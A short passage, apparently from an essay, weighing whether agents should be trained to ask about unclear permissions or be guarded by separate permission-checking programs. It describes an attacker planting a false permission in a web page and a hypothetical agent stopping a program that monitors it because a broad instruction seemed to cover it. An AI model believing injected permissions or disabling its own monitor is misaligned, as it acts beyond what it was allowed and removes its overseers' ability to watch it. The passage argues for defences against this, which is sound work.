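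Li and Zhao's proposal would be useful even with better data. An attacker can write a false permission into a web page, and a trained agent may believe it, whereas a separate program can check the actual permissions. An agent that asks about everything would also tire users, who would probably start approving its requests without reading them. The argument therefore applies to datasets that contain only requests and refusals, but it doesn't rule out teaching agents about permissions.

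Asking also works only if the agent notices that its permission is unclear. Suppose a company tells an agent to stop any background program that is slowing down a server, and one of those programs monitors the agent. The instruction seems to cover the monitor, so the agent might stop it without asking, even though whoever wrote the instruction may never have considered that program. A dataset could include cases like this, with asking the user as the preferred action. A permission check outside the model could protect the monitor even if the agent saw no reason to ask.
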